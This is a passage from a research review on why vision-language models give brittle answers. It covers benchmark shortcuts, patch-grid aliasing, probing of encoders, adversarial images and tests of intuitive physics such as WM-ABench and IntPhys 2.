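
$$\frac{M}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}} \ \text{ for text} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}} \ \text{ for images with text}$$

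where $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ measures how badly what suits one kind of data suits the other. With nine text-only examples for every one with an image, the terms are $0.1\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ and $0.9\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$. So the mathematics allows for much larger errors on images. But an upper limit says only how large an error could be, so the imbalance remains a plausible cause and not a proven one.

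### Naming events in damaged videos

The wording of a question about a video can also reveal much of the answer. If the question mentions a collision, a model can describe one without finding it in the video. Osmanli, Cheng and Gong (2026), in *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals*, therefore asked ten open models to name the event in a clip, give its start and end times, and draw a box around it. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.687 out of 1 for naming events, but its time intervals overlapped the correct ones by only 0.183 and its boxes by 0.056. No model's boxes averaged an overlap above 0.073. The low box scores may partly reflect errors in the target boxes, because software drew them and the researchers checked only about 120 of the 1,560 records by hand.

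They also shuffled the frames, blurred them and removed the colour, or replaced half of them with black. Eight of the ten models got a higher combined score on shuffled clips than on the originals. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 34% higher with half of the frames black. It is tempting to conclude that the models hardly used the video, but the combined score is a poor guide. For each clip it is

$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\left[\log(1-A+\epsilon)+\log(1-T+\epsilon)+\log(1-S+\epsilon)\right]$$

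where $A$, $T$ and $S$ are the scores for the event's name, time and place, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If any one of the three is perfect, its logarithm becomes very large and dominates the result. A few more exact names or times could therefore raise the score even if the models understood the clips no better.

Osmanli and colleagues found that the gains came mostly from clips on which a model had already done badly, and that shuffling usually hurt performance on clips it had handled well. They treat the changes as diagnostic signs, not proof of a cause. At most, the results suggest that these models could often produce part of an answer from badly damaged evidence.

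### Shortcuts in 115 video benchmarks

If models can pass many video benchmarks without watching the video, their scores are weak evidence of understanding, and models trained on similar questions have many shortcuts to learn. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Video-Index* for 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, using up to 300 questions from each. They measured the accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash with the video, then gave other systems, called attackers, progressively more information. A benchmark "breaks" at the first level of information where an attacker comes within five percentage points of Gemini's score.

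| What the attacker receives | Benchmarks that break |
|---|---|
| Only the answer options | 17 |
| The question and the options | 13 |
| Other questions from the benchmark, with answers | 5 |
| A single frame, or captions of the frames | 27 |
| Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| None of these is enough | 38 |

An attacker could break 35 benchmarks, or 30%, without receiving any visual information. The share was 19% for benchmarks released up to 2024 and 34% for those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suspect the share rose because language models now write many of the questions and leave patterns in the wording. The comparison includes only 26 older benchmarks, so the increase could also be due to chance.

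Not every break is evidence of a shortcut. If Gemini scores 28% on a test with four options, random guessing at 25% is enough to break it. Gemini scored near chance on several of the benchmarks that broke on options alone. Captions of 32 frames also describe much of what happens in a video, so a model that answers from them has real evidence.

When Song and colleagues shuffled the video frames in 51 benchmarks, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy. This is stronger evidence that the questions rarely depend on frame order than that the models can't use it. On TimeBlind, whose questions do depend on the order of events, shuffling the frames lowered GPT-5's score to below chance.

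The researchers also used the audit to build a harder test. They removed questions that small models could answer through shortcuts and kept 840 of the hardest, after Claude Opus 5 had checked the answers against the frames.

| System | With the video | Without the video |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, with tools | 79.3% | 18.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with tools | 71.5% | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, fixed frames | 56.8% | 21.3% |
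| Human volunteers | 55.0% | 17.5% |
| Molmo2-8B, best open model | 19.0% | 4.8% |

The tools let a model choose, crop and enlarge frames. GPT-6 Astra gained about 61 points from the video, so the known shortcuts can't explain most of its score. The comparison with the open models is less fair, because the filtering removed questions that small Qwen models got right. Claude Opus 5 may also have an advantage on answers it had approved. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that the strongest models of autumn 2026 answer questions about videos mainly by exploiting the wording.

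### Attempts to remove shortcuts

If shortcuts cause brittleness, training that makes shortcuts useless should reduce it. In the shop example, developers could add pairs of photographs that differ only in the sign to the training data. The light would be the same in both photographs, so the model would have to read the sign to improve on those pairs.

In *From Priors to Perception*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for videos of physical events. They made 828 pairs, each with one video that goes as expected and a similar one that doesn't. Some of the unexpected videos show something impossible, such as a vase shattering before it falls. Others show something possible but surprising, such as a ball rolling past a row of dominoes without touching them. They trained two open models on 660 pairs and had them describe what was visible before explaining and judging it.

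InternVL2.5-8B's paired accuracy on the other 168 pairs rose from 13.1% to 45.8%, and VideoLLaMA3-7B's rose from 13.7% to 41.7%. InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy rose from 13.1% to 50.6% on the unexpected videos but fell from 98.8% to 92.3% on the expected ones.

Matching the videos within each pair raised InternVL's score only slightly. Ordinary training on the same videos, without the descriptions or the pairing, brought it to 29.2%. Adding the descriptions and pairing each video with a random one from the same category raised this to 42.9%. Using the true partner instead raised it to 45.8%, a difference of five pairs out of 168.

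The improvement hardly carried over to IntPhys 2, a separate test in which models judge whether events in synthetic scenes are possible. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Possible events | Impossible events | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, before | 93.5 | 6.9 | 50.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, after | 45.5 | 56.7 | 51.1 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, before | 80.2 | 17.8 | 49.0 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, after | 54.7 | 49.8 | 52.3 |

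Zhao and colleagues say the reduction in bias generalises, and it does in a narrow sense. Before training, InternVL labelled nearly every event possible. Afterwards, it labelled 45.5% of possible events and 43.3% of impossible events as possible. It was no longer biased towards "possible", but it could still barely tell the two kinds of event apart.

Training InternVL only on impossible events lowered its paired accuracy on surprising but possible ones from 36.6% to 29.3%. The model may have learned a new shortcut, such as treating anything unusual as a violation of physics.

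Deng and colleagues had more success with misleading text. They fine-tuned two models on 1,000 examples, some with true, false or irrelevant descriptions. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 with false text rose from 50.8% to 82.7%. But true text helped it less after the training, raising its accuracy by only 2.8 points, compared with 7.3 before. The model seems to have learned to partly ignore the text, whether or not it was right.

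The benefit also varied between benchmarks. The next table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three kinds of text, on three benchmarks that the training hadn't covered.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a website's brand | 46.4 → 72.3 | 81.9 → 88.8 |
| DocVQA | 51.1 → 56.2 | 80.8 → 89.0 |
| MathVista | 41.0 → 41.6 | 53.9 → 57.2 |

Models can also learn to decline when they lack the right image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training on questions paired with the correct image, a blank one or a wrong one. Across ten base models, the rate of unfounded answers to blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models stopped inventing answers for blank images altogether, but some still answered when given a wrong image of the right type, such as a different scan of the same kind. They also refused some questions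 paired with the correct image. The training changed only weights added to the language model, so the vectors it received must already have contained enough information to tell a blank image from a real one.

### What shortcuts leave unexplained

A shortcut can coexist with a world model. A person who understands shops may still judge from across the street that one is open because its lights are on. In a trial by Zhao and colleagues, VideoLLaMA3 described a ball hitting dominoes when the ball had missed them. When they asked about a single frame, it correctly reported the gap. The model could therefore represent that part of the scene, yet it still gave the expected answer about the video.

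Geirhos and colleagues recommend never crediting a network with a high-level ability when shortcut learning can adequately explain its behaviour. This is sound advice for interpreting successes. For example, a high score on a benchmark that models can pass without the video is no evidence of a world model. But from a failure caused by a shortcut, we can learn which rule produced that answer, and little about what else the model has learned.

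The failure under a two-pixel shift is also hard to explain by shortcut learning. The shop model changes its answer when the lights go off because it relies on the light, but the window is still lit if the photograph moves by two pixels. The shift also preserved the objects, colours and background in the butterfly picture, so the usual cues still matched the correct answer.

Geirhos and colleagues list sensitivity to shifts of a few pixels among the problems they connect with shortcut learning. Some image classifiers rely on fine patterns that people can hardly see, and if a vision-language model relied on such a pattern, moving it across the grid of patches might change the answer. None of these experiments has traced a flipped answer to such a pattern. A model that had learned the right rule could be just as sensitive if its encoder produced different vectors for the same wing depending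 on where the grid cut it.

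## Information lost between the image and the answer

A model with detailed knowledge of butterflies can still miscount them if the picture it receives is poor or it doesn't use the picture well. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), a study of classic visual illusions, lists possible reasons why models keep an answer after the picture has changed, including low resolution, weak attention between text and image, language priors, and training that never rewards consistent answers. To find out which of these matter, researchers have to check what information from the picture remains at each stage of the model.

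### Resizing and the patch grid

Shrinking a picture destroys information that no later stage can recover. When LLaVA-1.5 reduces a picture from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 336 by 336, it keeps about 11% of the pixels, and a pen stroke three pixels wide becomes about one pixel wide.

Cutting an image into patches does not necessarily lose information. In Qwen2.5-VL, a patch of 14 by 14 pixels with three colour values each contains 588 numbers, and the encoder represents it with 1,280 numbers. But the grid makes the encoder's input depend on where things fall relative to the patch boundaries.

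A layer that keeps every second pixel turns a row of alternating black and white pixels into solid black. If the row moves by one pixel, the same layer turns it into solid white. Engineers call this aliasing, and the usual remedy is to blur the row before dropping pixels, which gives grey both times. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) found that the image classifiers of the time often changed their answer when an object moved by a single pixel. They traced much of this to layers that dropped pixels without enough blurring.

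Patches have a similar effect because the encoder moves across the image in steps of 14 pixels. A shift keeps each patch's contents together only if it is a multiple of 14 pixels. Qwen2.5-VL then merges patches in groups of four, so only a shift by a multiple of 28 pixels keeps the groups intact. Even that shift can move an object across the border between the windows to which most layers limit attention.

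*Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) found that large and varied training sets had not reliably taught modern image encoders to ignore small shifts. Shifting an image by one pixel still substantially changed the representations of many images in encoders including DINOv2 and an open version of CLIP.

Wani and colleagues added noise to pictures shown to vision-language models and found that noise in the fine detail flipped answers as effectively as noise in the coarse shapes. When they removed one band of detail after another, the margin between the top two answers shrank gradually. They infer that the models depend on coarse and fine patterns lining up, and that shifting, rotating and resizing a picture disturbs this alignment. That fits the aliasing account, but they didn't trace the disturbance to a particular layer.

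A more direct test would compare shifts of 27 and 28 pixels. If the grid were the main cause, the longer shift should flip fewer answers. Wani's group and the Bar-Ilan group used shifts of at most 16 pixels, so their results can't settle this.

More pixels don't always help, either. *SemVink* (2025) tested models on pictures with content hidden in a larger scene, which people can find by viewing the picture as if from further away. Models that missed the content at full size could find it after the researchers shrank the picture. The study attributes the failures to redundant background detail, which drew the models' attention away from the overall shape. Shrinking the picture added no information, so these models already had the knowledge they needed to recognise the content.

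### What the encoder preserves

The next possible fault is an encoder that gives visibly different pictures nearly the same vector, as CLIP did for the butterflies with open and closed wings. But the vectors may still preserve the difference. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are 0.32 apart, and a later stage could learn to use that gap.

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) used probes to find out what information is available at each stage. They trained a simple classifier on each of three sets of vectors, from the encoder, the connector and the language model's output, then compared the classifiers with the model's written answers. The table gives accuracy in percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

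| Task | Guessing | Encoder | Connector | Language model's vectors | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 6.6 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Dog breeds | 6.6 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Bird species | 6.6 | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Counting one to four objects | 25 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Left, right, above or below | 25 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

A probe could identify a dog's breed from the encoder's vectors 92% of the time, yet the model named it correctly only 20% of the time. Chandhok and colleagues suggest that the language model never learned to interpret this part of the vectors, since only 0.17% of the examples in LLaVA's fine-tuning data concerned dog breeds. A larger language model helped somewhat, raising the accuracy of LLaVA-NEXT's written answers from 31.0% with 7 billion parameters to 49.4% with 34 billion, but a probe on the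 larger model's encoder reached 91%.

The probe has an advantage because it trains on labelled examples of exactly the task it performs. Chandhok and colleagues also trained it on shuffled labels to check that it wasn't just memorising. So the vectors do contain information about the breed, but the language model may not have had a good opportunity to learn to extract it.

Spatial relations show the opposite pattern. The probe on the encoder got only 50% right, while LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 74% of these questions correctly. A text-only model got 25.6%, about the level of guessing, so LLaVA must have got the arrangement of objects from the encoder. The researchers conclude that the encoder loses this arrangement, but it must have passed on more than the probe could find. One likely reason the probe missed it is that the researchers averaged the vectors of all patches before training the probe,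 which discards much of the information about where each object was.

Takishita, Gala and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*. In three models with CLIP-type encoders, they blocked attention within the language model to test how far it makes up for weak visual vectors. They found that, despite CLIP's known limits, its vectors already contain semantic information in a form the language model can use.

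Chandhok and colleagues also repeated the object test with noise, blur and simulated snow. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy fell by 6.0 points in the encoder's probe but only 2.8 points in the written answers. They attribute this apparent robustness to poor transfer, since damage to the visual information has less effect on the answer when little of that information reaches it.

### When the language model overlooks what it receives

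*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compares vision encoders with full vision-language models, using almost no probe training. In one task, a dot marks a point in the first image and four lettered dots mark points in the second. The task is to choose the lettered dot that marks the same point of the scene under different light or from another angle. To read the encoder directly, the researchers took its vector for the patch under the first dot and picked the lettered dot with the most similar vector. They then gave the task to a full vision-language model with the same, unaltered encoder. The table gives percent accuracy with the DINOv2 encoder.

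| Task | Guessing | Encoder read directly | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the same point of a scene | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Find the same part of another object | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Find the part with the same use | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Choose the nearer object | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Choose the matching art style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
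| Choose the odd one out of three or four | 25–33 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

The full model did little better with the pictures than with a blank image, and sometimes did worse. It also favoured the same letters in both cases, so it seems to have answered largely from its language prior.

Part of the gap arises because Fu and colleagues gave the direct method the positions of the dots, whereas the full model had to find them and read their letters. But when they applied the direct method to the image vectors inside the language model, it kept working through nearly all the layers. The relevant detail had therefore reached the language model and was still there shortly before it answered.

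Fu and colleagues tried to fix this by adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt and tuning them on 1,000 examples, but this helped little. Training the language model helped more on most tasks than training the encoder or the connector, and according to the project page of *Hidden in plain sight*, it also improved attention to the image the most. However, the language model is by far the largest part, so it might have gained most from extra training even if the fault lay elsewhere. Most of the experiments also used an old language model, Vicuna 1.5 from 2023, and nobody outside the companies that own closed models can run such tests on them.

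Newer open models still seem to underuse the image. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) found that the deeper layers often attend to the right part of a picture even when the answer is wrong. Highlighting that part raised accuracy in the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families without any training. This gain is better evidence of underuse than the attention finding, because it shows that the models could do more with the same picture. A model could attend to a wing and still be unable to tell whether it is open.

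Long reasoning gives a model another chance to lose track of the image. *RECAP* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B at moments when their attention to the image rose above its average over the preceding 16 tokens. Blocking attention to the image at these moments lowered accuracy more than blocking it at others. Boosting attention at suitable points in failed attempts recovered some of the correct answers.

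Kang and colleagues then used these moments to guide training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on HallusionBench, a test of whether answers rely on the image, rose from 60.1 to 66.6, compared with 62.8 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its scores on two text-only tests hardly changed, so better general knowledge probably doesn't explain the gain. On MMVP, the set of picture pairs that CLIP confuses, its score rose by only 2.4 points. Looking at the picture again may help less when the encoder represents the key difference poorly.

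### From a small internal change to a different answer

Suppose a shift changes the last internal vector before the answer by an amount $\delta$. The language model scores each option by multiplying this vector with a fixed set of weights. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the weights for the two leading options, the margin $m$ becomes

$$m(x') = m(x) + (w_a - w_b)\cdot\delta$$

and the answer flips from $a$ to $b$ if the result is negative. Take a model that gives two options probabilities of 60% and 40%, a margin of about 0.4. If $w_a - w_b$ has length 2 and $\delta$ has length 0.3, the margin can change by anything from $-0.6$ to $+0.6$, depending on the direction of $\delta$. The same amount of internal change can flip the answer, make it more secure or have no effect.

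Wani and colleagues measured such changes in Qwen3-VL-2B and compared them with the typical distance between the vectors of unrelated pictures. A sideways shift moved the vector by 4.1% of that distance on average, and a rotation moved it by 8.8%. Rotations also flipped about twice as many answers as shifts. Overlaid instructions moved the vector by 77.7%, roughly 19 times as far as a shift, but flipped only about three times as many answers as shifts. Distance alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether the answer will change.

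The 77.7% is probably too high as a measure of what happened to the picture, because it comes from vectors the model produced while writing its answer and so includes the effect of writing different words. Vectors from just before the answer avoid this problem. Their similarity to the original averaged 0.989 after a shift and 0.866 after an overlay, which is still a clear difference.

Wani et al. call such drift behind an unchanged answer "hidden instability", but some drift is desirable. If a model represents where the butterflies are, its representation should change slightly when they move. Drift is a fault only when it affects something the question depends on, and the overall distance between the two representations can't show whether it does.

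They also measured how much neighbouring patches differ by summing the squared distances between the vectors of adjacent patches. This total tended to change more in pictures whose answers flipped. A shift changed it by about 10 on average, but the effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of 67, so the measure can't reliably identify which shifts will flip an answer.

Comparing instructions, random strings and empty boxes helps to separate the influence of the words from visual disturbance. An instruction flipped 19.2% of answers. Covering part of the picture explains about four of those percentage points and adding meaningless characters about two, which leaves nearly 13 for the content of the instruction.

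Qwen3-VL-2B still ignored most of the instructions. When its original answer was correct, an overlay naming a wrong option made it answer incorrectly in only 10.7% of cases. The published counts imply that the model changed about a third of its originally wrong answers. It mostly followed the overlay when the picture gave it little evidence for an answer, much as other models followed false captions when they were uncertain about an image.

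A narrow margin doesn't explain every flip, since in the butterfly example the shift must have greatly changed the evidence inside the model.

### BabyVision

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests basic vision with as little help from language as possible. Its 388 questions involve following a line through a tangle, finding the piece that fits a gap, counting stacked blocks or picking out the one figure that differs. In the main results, from January 2026, adults averaged 94.1% and the models scored as follows.

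| Model | Overall | Following lines and paths | Counting stacked blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | 43.4% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.4% | 34.9% | 15.9% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 30.2% | 15.7% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, with reasoning | 22.2% | 16.9% | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% | 13.7% | 9.1% |

About a third of the questions are multiple choice, so if each had four options, guessing on those alone would earn about 9%. On a 20-question version, where each question is worth five points, Gemini scored about 20 points below the average six-year-old. The children all came from one school. The models all predate the January test, and newer ones may do considerably better.

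Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to a "verbalization bottleneck". They argue that models translate pictures into language before reasoning about them, and so lose anything that words can't express well, such as the exact curve of an edge. In one example, Gemini traced a line through a maze in words but switched to another line at a crossing.

The architecture doesn't force a model to turn an image into words before answering, because the language model's later layers can attend to the image vectors directly. This bottleneck is more plausible as a tendency of models that write out their reasoning, because each written step keeps only part of what the picture contains.

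Further training gave the idea some support. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,400 similar puzzles with reinforcement learning, which mostly rewards better reasoning in text. The model's overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score for following lines and paths, the task hardest to put into words, fell from 10.8% to 9.6%.

If words are the main obstacle, letting models draw their answers should help. On a version for image generators, the best model, NanoBanana-Pro, solved 18.3% of the puzzles but none of the mazes or line-connecting tasks. This suggests that removing the need for words isn't enough, but it doesn't refute the idea that words are the main obstacle, because these were different models and the scoring required the exact route. Chen and colleagues also see signs of missing scene representations in the block-counting errors, because some blocks are hidden behind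 others. But a model that couldn't make out the visible edges would fail the same puzzles.

### Why adversarial images work

Adversarial images are deliberately altered to exploit the same sensitivity. Wani and colleagues changed each colour value by at most 8 steps on its 255-step scale, about 3%, and still caused errors in more than 79% of attempts. The error rate changed little when they altered only coarse patterns or only fine ones.

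Ilyas and colleagues (2019) offered an influential explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that image collections contain many faint patterns that really do help to predict the right label, although people don't notice them. Let $y$ be $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, and let $f(x)$ measure how strongly a pattern in image $x$ points to the first class. A pattern is useful but not robust when

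$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

Some image patterns predict the right class on average in ordinary images, but a small, well-chosen change $\delta$ to the image can make them predict the wrong one. Training a classifier to maximise accuracy encourages it to use such patterns because they help it classify ordinary images.

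To test this, Ilyas and colleagues made slight changes to images so that a classifier took them for another class, then labelled them with that class. The labels looked wrong to people, who might see a picture of a dog labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these images still classified ordinary, correctly labelled pictures far better than chance, so the slight changes must have carried real information about the classes.

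On this account, an adversarial error is evidence that a model relies on different features from the ones people use, but the model can still have a good deal of accurate knowledge. The experiments used image classifiers, so they don't establish that the same patterns cause the errors in vision-language models. Fine texture can't fully explain those errors either, since Wani and colleagues found that changes to coarse patterns worked about as well.

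### Replacing the picture with words

If a model loses information between the image and the answer, it should do better when someone describes the scene in words. Suppose a model can't identify which of the two butterfly photographs shows open wings. A person who hasn't seen the question could describe the second photograph as "an orange butterfly on a leaf, its wings pressed together above its back". If the model then answers "closed", it has the necessary knowledge but failed to get the facts from the photograph. If it still answers "open", better vision would not be enough to correct the error.

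Nobody appears to have tried this systematically on minimal pairs, but there is some indirect evidence. Chandhok and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim and Ji, who found that language models without images are good at the fine-grained classification that vision-language models do badly. In the experiments with misleading captions, adding a correct description to the picture removed about half of Qwen2-VL-7B's errors. But a correct description may contain the answer, in which case the model needs to know very little about the scene.

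The test also can't show why an answer flips when the image shifts by two pixels. The same description fits both versions, so a model that always picks its most probable answer would receive identical input and give the same answer both times. The test is more informative for minimal pairs, where the two descriptions must differ and the model has to interpret the difference.

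## Missing physical understanding as an explanation

One explanation of brittleness is that vision-language models lack many basic facts about how physical objects behave. If a model is told that a ball is rolling towards a solid brick wall and answers that it will come out on the other side, better vision won't correct the error, because what the model lacks is the fact that a solid wall stops a ball. Training mostly rewards these models for describing what is in a picture. People who caption a picture "a cup on a table" don't add that the cup will still be there when someone walks in front of it, since every reader knows that. On this view, the models never learn how objects persist, move and collide, so they rely on a scene's appearance, and their answers change when it does.

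Du, a Harvard computer scientist, makes part of this argument in the Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination*: "Language contains little direct information about how the physical world behaves." His team therefore trained its robot model on video.

Physical knowledge could make a model's answers more stable. A person who sees a ball roll behind a box expects it to come out again, and this expectation helps them interpret a blurred or missing frame. A model without that expectation has only the frames, so a change in how they look can more easily change its answer. This explanation fits errors about events best. Counting the butterflies in a photograph requires no knowledge of collisions, so the explanation covers the two-pixel shift only if we broaden it to say that the model doesn't represent the butterflies as lasting objects at all.

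If missing physical understanding explains the brittleness, models should fail simple physical questions even when they perceive the scene correctly, and their internal activations should contain little information about physical events. Systems trained to predict what happens next should also be less brittle.

### Simple questions about motion and cause

Gao and colleagues built WM-ABench to test perception and prediction separately. It has over 100,000 questions covering 23 abilities, with scenes from six simulators. The perception questions test whether a model can identify, for example, an object's colour, its position or which of two objects is moving faster. For the prediction questions, the model is given a starting state and has to choose which of several pictures shows what happens next, for example after a car turns left.

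The wrong options for the prediction questions are also outcomes from the simulator. Some start from the same state but follow a different action, such as turning right, while others follow the same action from a different state. A model therefore can't find the answer by rejecting pictures that look unrealistic.

In the published version, Gao and colleagues ran 660 experiments on 15 models. The detailed scores below, in percent, come from an earlier version with 11 models. The questions about motion come from one simulator, ThreeDWorld, and the predictions come from two others.

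| Task | Guessing | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen2-VL-72B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which an object moves | 25 | 69.4 | 66.1 | 85.4 | 98 |
| Which object moves faster | 33 | 59.7 | 70.2 | 63.5 | 90 |
| Shape of an object's path | 25 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 21.5 | 100 |
| Result of dropping an object (ManiSkill) | 25 | 83.9 | 79.4 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Result of dropping an object (Physion) | 25 | 49.4 | 60.1 | 59.2 | 86 |
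| Result of pushing an object (ManiSkill) | 25 | 30.3 | 33.5 | 20.0 | 100 |
| Result of a collision (Physion) | 25 | 39.2 | 47.5 | 30.4 | 100 |

The models could often tell which way an object was going but not whether its path was a line, a circle or a square. Gao and colleagues describe all the models as close to guessing on paths, and the highest score in the earlier version was 41.7%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two frames can be enough to show an object's direction, but the model has to combine many to identify its path. The weakness could therefore lie in combining frames rather than in understanding how things move.

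Qwen2-VL's predictions about dropped objects were almost perfect in one simulator and much worse in another. People also did worse in the second simulator, but their scores fell by 14 points, while the model's fell by 36. If Qwen2-VL had learned a general rule about falling, it could not always apply the rule when the scenes looked different. In the first simulator, it also did no better than guessing on pushes. These uneven results make it hard to say that the model either has or lacks physical understanding.

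#### Colour and speed

The models also let irrelevant properties influence their judgements. For example, they tended to judge blue objects as faster than green ones. To measure such effects, Gao and colleagues varied one property while holding the others constant and computed

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\bar p - p_i}{\bar p}\right|$$

where $p_i$ is the accuracy with the $i$-th value of the property, such as the $i$-th colour, and $\bar p$ is the average accuracy. If a model counts red objects correctly 80% of the time and blue ones 60% of the time, the average is 70% and the result is 14%. Colour affected counting by 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 17% for Qwen2.5-VL. Because the formula uses absolute differences, chance variation also pushes the result above zero, so Gao and colleagues counted only results of at least 5% as clear effects.

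A model that measured speed from an object's movement alone would give the same answer for any colour. But a model whose answer changes with colour doesn't necessarily represent colour as a cause of speed. People who know that two lines are equally long can still see one as longer in a visual illusion. Gao and colleagues note that human perception also mixes properties to some extent.

The models compared objects more accurately when the differences were larger, such as when one object was much faster or much bigger than the other. They had therefore connected words such as "faster" to the right physical quantity, at least roughly, but could not measure it precisely.

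#### Separating perception from prediction

Wrong predictions could come entirely from wrong perception. If a model misjudges which way two balls are rolling, it will mispredict their collision even if it knows the laws of mechanics. Gao and colleagues therefore selected the cases in which the models had answered all the relevant perception questions correctly. In these cases, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.1 points on collisions and rose by only 1.2 to 3.6 points on sliding and dropped objects. The researchers conclude that the models lack basic physical knowledge.

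This is the strongest evidence in WM-ABench for missing physical knowledge, but the selection doesn't rule out every perception problem. The answer options are pictures, and Gao and colleagues made the wrong ones look very similar to the right one. A model could correctly predict that the ball will stop just short of the wall and still fail to identify the matching picture. It could also know which ball is faster without knowing how much faster, which a prediction may require. Describing the four outcomes in words would help separate these possibilities.

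The tests also used models from 2024 and early 2025, and simulated scenes that may look unfamiliar to models trained mainly on real photographs and videos. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### Possible and impossible events

Infants look longer at events that violate their expectations, such as a toy passing through a wall. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method from developmental psychology to test AI systems. Its videos last about ten seconds and test understanding of four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths, and can't pass through each other. In each scene, something hides the critical moment or the camera turns away from it.

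Each scene comes in four versions, so that a model cannot judge an event by the movement alone. In one example, a silver ball rolls down a path. When a brick blocks the path, the ball can bounce off it but cannot roll straight through. Without the brick, the ball should roll straight on, and a sudden change of direction is impossible. The same two movements appear with and without the brick, so a model that uses only the movement gets half the answers right.

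The researchers asked the vision-language models whether each video was plausible. They tested predictive models by a different method. V-JEPA, for instance, has no way to answer questions. It predicts a vector $\hat z$ for a hidden part of a video, and the researchers compare this with the vector $z$ that the encoder produces when it receives that part. The difference serves as a measure of surprise:

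$$\text{surprise} = \|\hat z - z\|$$

An impossible event should produce a larger difference than a possible one. The table gives accuracy in percent on IntPhys 2 and on the original IntPhys, which has much simpler scenes. Guessing would get 50%.

| System | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.8 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
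| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Cosmos-4B (predicts compressed video) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The main scores slightly overstate the models' ability, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. A system that guessed on 1,012 videos would average 50%, but the best of 12 independent attempts would typically reach about 52.6%. GPT-4o's 53.8% is barely higher. The researchers ran each model only once on the held-out set, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.1%, a little more than two standard errors above guessing. Gemini probably has some sensitivity to impossible events, but very little compared with people.

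The hypothesis gets its best support from the original IntPhys benchmark. V-JEPA, which learned from video without captions, distinguished possible from impossible events almost perfectly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did little better than guessing. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) compared V-JEPA with untrained networks on three such tests and found that it did better on most physical concepts. They conclude that learning to predict video in a learned representation is enough to develop an understanding of intuitive physics. The comparison with Gemini isn't entirely fair, because researchers can compare V-JEPA's prediction errors on two closely matched videos, whereas Gemini had to judge each video alone.

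V-JEPA's score fell from 98.3% to 53.8% on the more realistic scenes of IntPhys 2, although the two tests cover mostly the same physical principles. Limited memory may explain part of the drop, because these models typically process only 16 to 32 frames at a time and IntPhys 2 hides objects for longer. But the more cluttered scenes alone might have been enough to disrupt its predictions. Either way, a system that had apparently learned some physics lost most of its ability to detect violations when the setting changed.

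The strongest vision-language models of 2026 seem to have no published IntPhys 2 scores. Zhao and colleagues tested two open models from before 2026, which did little better than guessing even after training on impossible events. The newest models might do better, given GPT-6 Astra's high score on difficult video questions in the *Video-Index* study. But those questions weren't designed to test intuitive physics, so that result isn't conclusive.

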